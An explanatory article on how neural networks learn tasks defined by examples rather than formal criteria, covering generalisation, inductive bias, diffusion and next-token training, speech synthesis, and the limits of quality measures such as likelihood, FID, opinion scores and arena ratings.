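# Whether learned systems generalise on tasks defined by examples rather than formal quality criteria

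## What does it mean to define a task by examples?

Sorting a list of numbers has a complete formal definition. An output is correct if no number is smaller than the one before it and the list still holds exactly the numbers it started with. A few lines of code can check both conditions for any list. Drawing a convincing human face has no such definition. One can write down some requirements, such as two eyes at roughly the same height with a nose below them, but a drawing can meet all of them and still look wrong, and nobody knows how to write a complete set.

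There are, however, billions of pictures of faces. Machine learning fits a program to data instead of having people write its rules by hand. The program is now usually a neural network, a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers step by step until the outputs resemble the examples. These networks produce photographs, voices and essays that people often take for real. It is much less clear how well they work beyond the examples they learned from, and for a face or an essay that question is hard even to state, because success has no formal test.

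The classic explanation of why the list of requirements stays unfinished is Michael Polanyi's argument in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. They can recognise a familiar face among a million others, but usually cannot say how. A programmer who has to state every rule cannot write down what people are unable to explain. Learning from examples avoids this problem because people only have to use their tacit knowledge, by taking photographs or labelling them, and the training procedure infers the mapping from inputs to outputs.

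When a task is defined only by examples, accidental features of those examples become part of the definition. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, mentions vision models that struggle to identify a horse that isn't on grass, because the horses in their training photographs so often stood in pastures. An article in Communications of the ACM attributes several problems with deployed AI, including dataset bias and poor robustness, to learning tacit knowledge from data while ignoring the explicit knowledge people could supply.

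### How people specify a task, and how they judge the output

People often confuse the question of how to tell a learner what to do with the question of how to judge whether its output is good. A pair of slogans from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy comes close to separating them. In an O'Reilly article's version, conventional software "easily automates what you can specify", while neural networks easily automate what you can verify. Karpathy reasons, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), that a network can practise a task if it can make many attempts and receive a score for each. According to the O'Reilly article, verification might prove harder than training the models.

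The two questions have independent answers, so they make a grid:

| | A formal check settles it | Resemblance or opinion settles it |
|---|---|---|
| **A rule or instruction states the task** | Sorting a list | An essay written to a brief |
| **Examples state the task** | A grid puzzle | Generating a face |

An essay brief can state the subject, length and audience, and a program can count the words, but whether the essay is good remains a matter of opinion. In a grid puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after the same transformation, and has to apply that transformation to a new grid. Nobody tells the solver the rule, but every cell of the answer is either right or wrong, which is why researchers use such puzzles as a benchmark.

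An *example-defined task* is one for which people can show or recognise good outputs but have no complete formal test for them. Drawing faces and writing essays are example-defined tasks. A *checkable task* is one whose outputs a program can mark right or wrong. The grid puzzle is checkable, however its rule is conveyed. Face generation shows the limits of Karpathy's slogan, because a network can learn to draw faces by getting closer to the training examples, even though no program can verify a face.

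### The vocabulary of generalisation

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a task simple enough for everyone to agree on what counts as new, which was drawing a circle of a given radius. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, on pictures 64 pixels square. Each picture showed one circle and was labelled with its radius, one of the 16 whole numbers from 5 to 20 pixels. After training, the researchers supplied a radius and used a short program to separate the generated circle from the background. The program counted the output as correct if the area it shared with the requested circle was at least 90% of the area the two covered together. The model learns from examples and a rule marks the result, so the task belongs in the same cell of the grid as the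 puzzle. The rule makes generalisation exactly measurable, although drawing circles doesn't require a neural network.

The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, treated as a probability distribution. For the circles, it is the drawing program that picks one of 16 radii. *Held-out data* are examples from the same source that the training procedure never uses, and they are the ordinary test of whether a network has learned anything general. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, by François Chollet, shows why they are necessary by training a network on a standard collection of handwritten digits whose labels have been shuffled so that they have nothing to do with the images. The error on the training images falls steadily, because the network has room to store each image with its arbitrary label, but the error on held-out images never improves. Held-out data become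 a less reliable test when a developer keeps adjusting a model after looking at its held-out score, because this slowly fits the model to that set. Chollet therefore recommends keeping a further set that nobody touches until the end.

Beyond being held out from training, a request can be new in three ways. *Interpolation* means handling unseen values between those seen in training, such as a circle of radius 12.5. *Extrapolation* means handling values outside that range, such as a radius of 25. *Composition* means combining familiar elements in a new way. For example, a model that has seen red circles and blue squares might have to draw a blue circle.

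*Out of distribution* describes inputs or requests that the training distribution makes very rare or impossible. Radius 25 clearly qualifies. Radius 12.5 also meets the literal definition because the drawing program never picks it, which suggests that the category is less clear-cut than it sounds.

Held-out data give no information about such cases. Suppose that P is the training distribution and Q is the distribution the model meets in use. The error under Q is then the error on the training examples, plus the gap between those examples and P as a whole, plus the gap between P and Q. Held-out data reveal only the first of the two gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists the usual names for what can go wrong in the second:

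- Under covariate shift the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. Users might ask mostly for large circles.
- Under label shift the mix of answers changes while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change.
- Under concept shift the rule itself changes. The number might come to mean the diameter.
- Under subpopulation shift the same groups are present in different proportions.

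Each name carries an assumption about what stays fixed, and any guarantee about performance under Q rests on that assumption being true.

### Why examples never settle the rule

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 fits more than one rule. Doubling gives 32 as the next number. Another rule counts the largest number of regions a disc can be divided into by straight lines joining every pair of n points on its rim. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31. The formula for this rule, 1 + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, fits the five examples exactly, as doubling does. In fact, for any sixth number, there is a polynomial that gives the five values followed by that number.

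More data would rule out some of the rules that fit the examples but leave infinitely many. Conklin makes this point about language, where no dataset can cover the endless sentences that nobody has yet uttered. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, Conklin holds that data underspecify the generalisations that produced them. So a learner that goes beyond its examples must prefer some of the rules that fit them over others. This preference is its *inductive bias*, and in a neural network it comes from the architecture and the training method. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning cannot occur without an inductive bias, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) recounts.

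Under the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems with yes-or-no answers. This is because, of all the possible labellings that agree with the training examples, half assign a yes to any given unseen input and half assign a no, so any guess about that input is right in half the cases.

The theorem's discouraging implication for machine learning depends on giving every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings are patternless. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Of all strings of a given length in bits, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Real data are far more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues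 used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. Even counting the network, the compressed labels were far shorter than a plain listing, which would almost never be possible if the labels were assigned at random. They also found that language models favour simple number sequences, even before training.

A learner that prefers simple rules therefore does well in a world where simple rules are common. The gain can be large, because each bit of complexity it can safely rule out halves the number of candidate rules. But the learner can still be wrong. It would answer 32 for the sequence above, which is incorrect if the examples came from the disc.

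### Is "out of distribution" a sharp category?

Researchers who want a sharp boundary between interpolation and extrapolation usually use the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used this definition and noted that in a space of many dimensions, even a new example from the training distribution tends to fall outside the hull, because nearly all the volume of a shape lies close to its surface.

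Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used that observation to argue against the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. They start from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of the earlier ones goes to zero unless there are more than 2^(d/2)/d earlier points. The theorem describes a limit, but as a rough guide, the threshold at 100 dimensions is about 11 trillion examples, and even a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 dimensions.

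Balestriero and colleagues then checked real images. To answer the objection that a network works on an internal description of an image rather than on its pixels, they passed images through a trained network with 512 internal coordinates and tested random subsets of those coordinates. With 10 coordinates, between 90% and 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 coordinates, the figure was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and 0% for CIFAR. Since networks do well on these test images, the researchers concluded that working outside the hull is normal in machine learning and a poor indicator of failure.

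Chollet's account of generalisation suggests a reply. Natural images occupy a tiny, smoothly connected part of the space of possible pixel arrays, called a *manifold*, and a network interpolates along that manifold rather than straight through the surrounding space. In the circle example, the pixel-by-pixel average of a circle of radius 10 and one of radius 20 is a disc with a half-grey ring around it, not a circle of radius 15. If the pictures are pure black and white, no circle is a weighted average of other circles, so every new size lies outside the hull in pixel space. But if circles are described by their radius, one of radius 12.5 lies between those of radius 12 and 13.

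Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested the idea on networks that classify digits and CIFAR photographs. He trained a second network to compress the activity of the last internal layer, which had 128 units, and then reconstruct it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and the great majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images in that compressed space. The networks can therefore be said to interpolate there, but Bonnasse-Gahot found no obvious relation between the share of test images inside the hull and accuracy. How close a test image lay to the training images did predict accuracy.

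In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) judges that both sides are probably right: most predictions fall outside the hull but close to the manifold. Freeborn also retells an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which shows that whether an input resembles the training data can depend on how the input is described. Marcus trained a small network to output whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It handled other even numbers nearby but produced nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, but in binary it ends in 1, like every odd number, and the training set contained only numbers ending in 0.

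*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) still relies on the convex hull, predicting that language models will fail catastrophically on scientific data outside the hull of their training examples in the models' high-dimensional internal space. If the counts by Balestriero and colleagues also hold in that space, nearly everything language models get right is outside the hull too, so the failure that the paper reports on an electrical short-circuit experiment needs another explanation. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the same difficulty in modelling materials atom by atom, where a hull test in many dimensions labels most points out of distribution, which makes the label nearly useless.

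Language models add a practical problem, since their training text is so vast that it is hard to name anything it surely lacks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this with a small model that reads one character at a time and learns only from TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors. Misspelled words are then new to the model, and the experimenters can vary the degree of novelty by changing the share of words they misspell. shash42's blog post *Does "generalization" generalize?* argues for treating novelty as a matter of degree in general. It holds that "out of distribution" is neither a discrete nor a fixed category, and that the useful quantity is how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. That distance can be measured for circles, in pixels beyond radius 20, but there is no agreed unit for faces or essays.

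## How does a network learn to produce images, speech and text from examples?

To train a neural network, the training procedure computes an error, called the *loss*, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. No formal test for faces or essays can supply this number, so each training method uses a substitute that a computer can calculate from the examples. For text, the substitute measures how well the network predicts the next word. For images, it usually measures how well the network identifies noise that a program has added to a picture. Current speech systems use both methods.

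### Text: predicting the next token

Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability that a text starts with "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". A network that predicts the next token can also generate text. A program picks a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Researchers call this *autoregressive* generation.

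No one has to label the training text, because it already contains the next token. Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2025) say in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Large Language Models* that language models gain grammar, factual knowledge and the beginnings of reasoning from training to predict next or hidden words. Most of these models are *transformers*, networks with an attention mechanism that relates the words of a text to each other, however far apart they are. Next-token prediction is still the first and largest stage of training for the language models behind today's chatbots.

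The usual loss is the *cross-entropy*. For each position in the text, it takes the probability q that the network gave to the token that came next, and computes −log₂ q. The result is 0 if q = 1, 1 if q = ½, and very large if q is close to 0. The loss is the average over all positions.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, *tea*, *coffee* and *water*, and the training text contains the phrase "I would like some" eight times. *Tea* follows four times, *coffee* twice and *water* twice. Four possible predictions give these losses:

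| Tea | Coffee | Water | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.58 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.50 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.82 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.34 |

The loss is always lowest when the network's predictions match the frequencies in the data. If p is a token's frequency and q is its predicted probability, the loss exceeds its minimum by the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over the vocabulary, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token. The network gives each token a raw score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is proportional to q − p, so training raises the scores of tokens whose predicted probability is too low and lowers the scores of those whose probability is too high.

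In real text, almost every long passage occurs only once, so there are no frequencies to count. The network has to apply what it learned from similar passages, and which passages count as similar depends on its inductive bias, not on the loss.

### Images: removing noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that diffusion models could produce high-quality images. Their training procedure repeats a short loop. A program takes a training image x₀, picks a random step t between 1 and 1,000, draws random noise ε of the same size as the image and mixes the two:

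xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a falls from almost 1 at step 1, where the image is nearly clean, to almost 0 at step 1,000, where almost only noise remains. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε̂. The loss is the average squared difference between the actual noise and the estimate, ‖ε − ε̂‖². The program drew the noise itself, so, as with the next token, nobody has to label the right answer.

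To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards from step 1,000 to step 1. At each step it computes

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − β · ε̂ / √(1 − a)) / √(1 − β) + σ · z

where β is the small share of noise that step t adds in the forward direction (from 0.01% at the first step to 2% at the last), z is fresh random noise and σ sets its strength. In words, the program subtracts a little of the estimated noise, rescales the image and adds a smaller amount of new noise, which it leaves out at the final step.

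The noise is removed in many steps because a single estimate would average all the possible originals. Suppose each picture has only one pixel, half the training pictures are black (−1) and half are white (+1), and a is 0.8. If the noisy pixel has a value of 0.3, the original was white with a probability of about 94%. The network minimises the squared error by giving the average of the possible clean values, weighted by their probability, which here is about 0.87. If the noisy value is 0, black and white are equally likely and the best estimate is grey, which appears in none of the training pictures. In a photograph, the same averaging produces a blur. When the noise is removed gradually, the image moves towards one of the possibilities, and later estimates are sharper because fewer originals remain plausible.

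The estimated noise also gives the *score*, the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy images. The score points in the direction in which an image becomes more probable fastest. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) gives the conversion as

score ≈ −ε̂ / √(1 − a)

For the noisy pixel at 0.3, the best noise estimate is −1.07 and the score is +2.4, so the probability rises towards white. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) explains that the score can also be calculated from a prediction of the clean image, using Tweedie's formula. According to *Generative Models* (2026), the original loss for learning the score directly becomes numerically unstable when the added noise is very small, and early diffusion models avoided this by dropping a scaling factor and predicting the noise.

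A network can learn where training images are dense in the space of possible images, and use this in place of a definition of a good image. Minimising the training loss completely would go too far, because a perfect denoiser for a finite set of images would only generate copies of them.

The choice of loss also involved human judgement. Ho and colleagues first derived a loss from probability theory, which gives each noise level a particular weight. They then tried leaving out the weights, which shifts the emphasis away from nearly clean images. On CIFAR-10, this improved the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17. But the model trained with the weights was slightly better at encoding test images, which is what the original loss measures. It needed at most 3.70 bits per colour value, compared with 3.75 without the weights. Ho and colleagues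 found that most of those bits went on details that people cannot see, which helps explain why leaving out the weights produced better images despite the slightly worse encoding.

Many newer systems use a variant called *flow matching*. *MiniDog* (2026) describes a small generator of dog pictures trained this way. The program mixes an image z₀ with noise ε along a straight path, zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity along the path, ε − z₀. Generation starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps. Adding (1 − t) times the velocity to the noisy image gives the noise, so predicting the velocity is another way of predicting the noise.

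Large systems also work on compressed images rather than on pixels. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate network, an autoencoder, that shrinks an image by a factor of 16 in each direction and stores 64 numbers at each remaining position. This reduces a picture 1,024 pixels square from about 3.1 million colour values to about 262,000 numbers. A transformer removes the noise from this compressed version, and the autoencoder turns the result back into pixels.

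Next-token prediction competes with diffusion and also works for images if an encoder first turns them into a sequence of tokens. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described the image generator in ChatGPT as autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier diffusion model DALL·E. OpenAI has disclosed less about how its later image models work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported in April 2026 that the company declined to say whether Images 2.0 used diffusion, next-token prediction or a mixture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* names broad sources of training data but no architecture.

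OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst ranked first in late November 2026 on Arena, a site where people vote between images without knowing which model made them, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The method is clearer for the seventh-placed model, which Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes as a diffusion model with 20 billion parameters, trained with a flow-matching loss.

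### Adversarial training: learning the criterion itself

Before diffusion, the best image generators mostly came from adversarial training, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It uses two networks: a *generator*, which turns random numbers into images, and a *discriminator*, which estimates how likely each image in a mixture of real and generated ones is to be real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and changing the generator so that its images receive higher estimates. The discriminator learns what makes an image look real from the examples, without a person specifying it, and keeps revising what it has learned as the generator improves.

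The ideal generator again matches the training distribution. If an image has density p among the real images and g among the generated ones, the best possible discriminator gives it a probability p / (p + g) of being real. When the two distributions match, this probability is one half for every image, and the discriminator can only guess. In practice, training was unstable, and generators often produced a few convincing kinds of image but left out others. Ho and colleagues' diffusion model did about as well as the best comparable adversarial model in their 2020 comparison, with an FID of 3.17 against 3.26.

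Some image systems kept an adversarial loss for training the autoencoder. The Qwen team removed it from theirs in 2026 because they found it largely redundant at large scale, but a related idea helps speed up their generator. The full model needs 40 steps per image, so the team trained a second model, the student, that needs only four. An auxiliary network learns the score of the student's images, while the full model provides the score it learned from real images. The difference between the two scores indicates how to change each of the student's images. The auxiliary network has to keep learning as the student changes, much as a discriminator does.

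### Speech: from raw samples to tokens

Digital sound is a list of numbers that record air pressure, often 16,000 or more per second. WaveNet, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, treated this list like text, predicting each number from the ones before it by choosing among 256 possible levels. Its speech sounded much more natural than that of earlier systems, but a ten-second sentence required 160,000 predictions in a row.

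Current systems predict a compressed version instead. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) describes how CosyVoice2, a widely used open system, turns text into sound:

1. A language model reads the text and predicts a sequence of speech tokens.
2. A flow-matching network turns the tokens into a *mel spectrogram*, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment.
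3. A third network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

The speech tokens come from a network trained to recognise words rather than to reproduce sound, so they can leave out much of the acoustic detail, which flow matching has to supply. The language model in CosyVoice2 started as Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary text model with about half a billion parameters. *Phoenix TTS* (2026) uses the same text model, which produces speech tokens one at a time until it predicts an end-of-speech marker. It is trained to predict the next token, as in the tea and coffee example, but the tokens it predicts represent sounds.

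*Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026), a paper about watermarking synthetic audio, describes state-of-the-art speech models as an autoregressive core followed by flow matching. This is good evidence about systems with published designs, but weaker evidence about commercial ones. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition* reported in July 2026 that Alibaba's model narrowly led a ranking of commercial voices, ahead of Simba 3.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, but such a ranking compares only the speech the models produce.

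### Prompts, reference voices and guidance

The training described so far teaches the network what images or sentences are like in general. To produce what a user asks for, it also needs *conditioning*, which means receiving extra information with every training example. An image generator receives a caption with each picture and learns which pictures go with which captions. In Qwen-Image-2.0, a model trained on both language and images first converts the caption into lists of numbers, which the denoising transformer processes together with the noisy image.

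An image generator depends on what its training captions were like. The Qwen team trained theirs largely on detailed descriptions, but users often type a few vague words. So the team had a language model remove particulars such as lighting and background from detailed captions, then trained another model to restore them. This second model expands a user's prompt before the image generator receives it.

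Given a short recording, speech systems can imitate a voice that was not in their training data. CosyVoice2 puts the recording's transcript and speech tokens before the new text, so that the language model continues in the same manner. The flow-matching network does something similar with the spectrogram. In *TTSonic* (2026), the spectrogram of the reference recording stays fixed at the beginning while the network fills in the rest, and the program cuts off the reference part before making the sound wave. This works because training recordings usually have one speaker throughout, so the most probable continuation is in the same voice.

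Image generators often follow their prompts too loosely, and *classifier-free guidance* is the standard remedy. During training, a program leaves out the caption at random, 10% of the time for Qwen-Image-2.0, so that one network learns to remove noise both with and without a caption. During generation, the network makes both estimates, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε̂(without caption) + w · (ε̂(with caption) − ε̂(without caption))

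Setting w = 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and a larger w moves the image further in the direction of the caption. The effect is roughly to multiply the probability of each image by the w-th power of the probability that it would carry the caption.

Suppose the training images contain equal numbers of close-up portraits of dogs and park scenes with a dog in the distance, and that 90% of the portraits but only 30% of the park scenes have the caption "dog". With w = 1, the prompt "dog" produces portraits 75% of the time, which matches their share of the training images with that caption. With w = 3, the ratio of portraits to park scenes rises from 3 to 1 to 27 to 1, so portraits make up 96% of the output. The pictures are more obviously of dogs, but very few are park scenes. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, who introduced the method in 2022, also found that apparent quality rose as variety fell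 in their experiments on ImageNet.

Language models have a comparable setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of one half, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so *tea*, *coffee* and *water* go from 50%, 25% and 25% to 67%, 17% and 17%. Both adjustments move the output away from the training distribution. Their popularity suggests that people don't want a faithful sample of the examples, many of which are mediocre.

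### The loss doesn't distinguish good examples from bad ones

Next-token prediction, denoising and adversarial training all reach their optimum when the generated outputs follow the same distribution as the examples. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it said it had trained its models on "the joint distribution of online images and text", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o image generation to ChatGPT and Sora* (2025). That distribution includes badly lit snapshots and careless writing. If one of the eight people in the drinks example had written "cofee", the prediction with the lowest loss would give the misspelling a probability of one eighth. Similarly, a blurred photograph counts in the denoising loss just as a sharp one does.

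Developers therefore put much of their effort into choosing the examples. The Qwen team's filters remove duplicates, images that don't fit their captions and, at higher resolutions, images with low scores for technical quality or visual appeal. The last 10,000 of about 960,000 training steps use only strictly filtered images that people helped to select. If the generator fails because it has seen too few examples of something, the team looks for more and adds them to the next round of training.

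In speech, the two parts of the system need different examples. The TTSonic team found that the language model benefits most from a wide range of languages, subjects and difficult pronunciations, while the flow-matching network is more sensitive to recording quality. A noisy recording of a rare word can help the language model learn to pronounce it, but the flow-matching network would also learn the noise. Even the best selection of examples only changes which distribution the network imitates, so the Qwen and TTSonic teams both then train on rewards for better output. Qwen's rewards come from models of human preferences.

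## How is quality measured when no formula defines it?

Researchers measure the quality of images, speech and text either by comparing the outputs with the examples or by asking for someone's opinion. The two methods often give different results.

### Likelihood

*Likelihood* is the probability a model gives to held-out data. Researchers report its logarithm, in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A language model's cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood averaged over tokens.

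Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed how little likelihood has to do with the look of the outputs. Take a good image model with density p and a source of pure noise with density q, and build a third model that uses the good one 1% of the time:

m(x) = 0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x)

Almost everything this model produces is noise. But m(x) is never smaller than 0.01 · p(x), so

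ln m(x) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100

If a model is changed to produce noise 99% of the time, its log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100, about 4.6 nats, per image. On CIFAR-10, two models can differ by thousands of nats. Ho and colleagues' diffusion model, trained with the original loss weights, needed at most 3.70 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, or about 7,900 nats in all. The noise would add only 0.002 bits per colour value, so on these figures the noisy version would still beat the model trained without the weights, which needed 3.75 bits.

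Conversely, a program that stores the training images and adds imperceptible noise to them produces excellent pictures but gives unseen images a very low likelihood. Theis and colleagues concluded that likelihood and appearance are largely independent. Likelihood still matters for other uses, such as filling in a missing part of a real photograph. The mixture does this almost exactly as the good model would, because the noise source gives the visible part such a low probability.

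Adversarial generators don't provide a likelihood, so researchers used to estimate one by placing a small bell curve around each generated image and adding the curves up. On handwritten digits, this estimate was 243 nats for samples from the true distribution but 313 for a crude model that Theis and colleagues built by clustering the training images.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

The FID figures by which Ho and colleagues compared their image generators are *Fréchet Inception Distances*. To compute one, a program passes tens of thousands of generated images, and a reference set of real ones, through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Just before choosing a category, the network describes each image with 2,048 numbers, called features. The program then compares the averages and the spread of these features:

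FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μ is the list of feature averages, Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The subscripts stand for real and generated images. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and 5.5 and 1 in the generated ones, the distance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, mostly because the generated images vary too little.

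A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, but FID often ranks image generators differently from the way people do. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 paid participants. Each participant saw one image at a time, either from one of 41 generators or from that generator's training data, and judged whether it was real. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of bedroom photographs, people mistook diffusion models' images for real ones more often than they did other models' images. On faces, diffusion models did about as well as the others. Adversarial models nevertheless often had the better FID.

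The distance disagrees with people's judgements partly because of what the Inception network responds to. Stein and colleagues mapped which regions of an image most affected the distance. In portraits, those regions were typically outside the face, and in bedrooms they covered a single object that matched the ImageNet category the network had assigned. In their data, replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained on images without category labels, resolved the disagreement.

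The formula also uses only the averages and covariances of the features. *Cursive* (2026) reports Chen's demonstration that unrecognisable images can get a better FID than real held-out photographs if they match those two statistics.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained generators to minimise FID directly. Real ImageNet photographs that were not in the training set score 1.68 against the training photographs. The best generators scored 0.72, and since lower is better, they beat the real photographs on this measure. But in a blind comparison of picture grids, people chose real photographs more often than the output of any generator tested. The study collected 2,929 votes from only 17 people, and some of those votes compared generators with each other, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

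Yang and colleagues also trained one generator to match the features of newer networks instead. With one of these networks, the generator's FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71, yet the versions trained with newer networks produced better-formed objects than the version with the lowest FID. When the researchers pushed the Inception-based scores to an extreme, the images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts but still had an FID of 2.09.

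FID can also get worse as quality improves, without being wrong. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, generated pictures with an older diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Using more denoising steps improved the score from ImageReward, a *reward model*, which is a network trained on human judgements to predict how good an output is, but made FID worse. Two thirds of the increase in FID lay along a single direction in feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. With more steps, the model's pictures became simpler and less like COCO's. FID measured a real difference from the reference photographs, but someone who wants a clear picture of a dog may not consider it a fault.

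Stronger classifier-free guidance, which moves the output away from the training distribution, has the same effect on the two scores. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) found the same conflict with another reward model, PickScore, which got worse at the guidance setting with the lowest FID. For video, the usual version of the distance takes its features from a network trained to recognise actions, and Lee and Kim recount that this version barely penalises flicker.

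### Opinion scores for speech

Speech researchers mostly measure quality by asking listeners to rate recordings. In a *mean opinion score* test, people rate one recording at a time from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the ratings are averaged. For *MultiVox* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, ten experts rated how human the voices sounded when reading questions that had to convey cues such as emotion. Professional actors scored 4.5, the commercial system ElevenLabs 3.3 and the open system CosyVoice 2.1.

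The 3.3 means little outside that test. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) warn in their guide for reviewers, *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, that nobody can meaningfully compare opinion scores across papers, or even across separate tests. One reason is that listeners tend to use the whole scale, however good or bad the recordings are. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) studied this habit in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, using a series of tests that narrowed the selection to better and better systems. The same recording might score 4.2 among robotic voices but only 3 among excellent ones.

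Loudness and how much listeners like the speaker also affect the ratings. Cooper and colleagues add that "naturalness" is underspecified, and that some papers report it after asking listeners a differently worded question. They recommend putting all the systems being compared into the same test.

Simple tests of isolated sentences have also become saturated and no longer reliably separate good systems. A more sensitive method is to play listeners two recordings of the same text. In *TTSDS2* (2025), listeners rate one recording against the other from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better).

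### Arenas and the Bradley-Terry model

Arena ranks language models as well as image generators. Its users vote for one of two answers to their prompt, for a tie or for "both bad". The site turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model a single number R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A program chooses the ratings that make the actual votes as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising a cross-entropy loss. A model rated 100 points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%, of the votes between them. With a 400-point gap, it should win about 91%.

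Only the differences between ratings have meaning. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating cannot show whether even the top model is any good. *RSI Arena* (2026) fits its ratings the same way as Arena and counts a vote of "both bad" as half a win for each model, just as it counts a tie between two excellent answers.

Giving each model a single rating also assumes that rating differences add up. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, equivalent to a lead of about 105 rating points, but their results against other models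 implied 60.3%, or about 73 points. A likely explanation is that closely related models share most of their quirks, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. The error matters to a developer who wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one, but correcting it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

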